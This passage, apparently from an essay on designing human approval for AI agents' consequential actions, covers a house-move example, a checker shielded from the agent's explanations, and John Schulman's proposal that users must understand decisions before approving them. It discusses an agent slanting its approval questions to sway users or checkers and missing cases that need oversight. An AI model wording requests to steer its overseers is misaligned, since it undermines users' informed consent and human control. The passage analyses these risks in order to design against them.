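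The message also determines what the user's reply authorizes. A user who replies "cancel it" has agreed to end the contract on the 16th for $200. If the provider then asks for $290, the agent needs to ask the user again.

The agent trying to finish the job also writes the question, so its wording may sway the user. Anthropic's engineers kept the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent couldn't persuade it, but a user who reads the agent's question has no such protection. The software could reduce this risk by taking the price, date and recipient directly from the contract or the proposed action rather than from the agent's summary. The agent would still choose which alternatives to mention and which one to recommend.

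### Should users have to understand before they approve?

A user can approve a request without reading it, even if it is well written. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggests building AI systems that ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a sufficiently large transaction. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK", so the AI system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman is mainly concerned about a future in which AI systems run companies, and perhaps armies and governments, much faster than people can.

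Schulman calls the idea "deeply flawed" and raises two objections. Approval slows work down, so there would be a lot of pressure to drop the requirement. The more serious objection, in Schulman's view, is that regulators, once involved, would face pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. Schulman's example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. If every occupation did the same, people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

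The objection about regulators matters less for a personal agent, which can use the requirement without any new law. Schulman thinks a version of the requirement would already be useful when an assistant is about to spend its user's money or give a password to another site. But the pressure to drop it would be just as strong, since people already turn off much simpler prompts. So an agent could realistically require understanding for only a handful of decisions a year, such as signing a lease.

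The proposal also relies on the model to enforce its own limit. If an agent doesn't notice that the landlord's email is important, it won't ask the user to understand it, so a fixed list or a checker would have to trigger at least some of these requests.

A compulsory quiz could also conflict with the user's right to decide. Patients may decline to hear about the risks of an operation and still consent to it, and a user who trusts the agent might reasonably want to skip the quiz. That is a reason to let users waive it when the decision mainly affects themselves, but the waiver should be chosen deliberately beforehand, not offered as another button beside "OK". For most decisions in a house move, a much simpler test would be enough. Before accepting the $180 deduction, for example, the agent could ask the user to enter how much of the $1,500 deposit they expect to get back.
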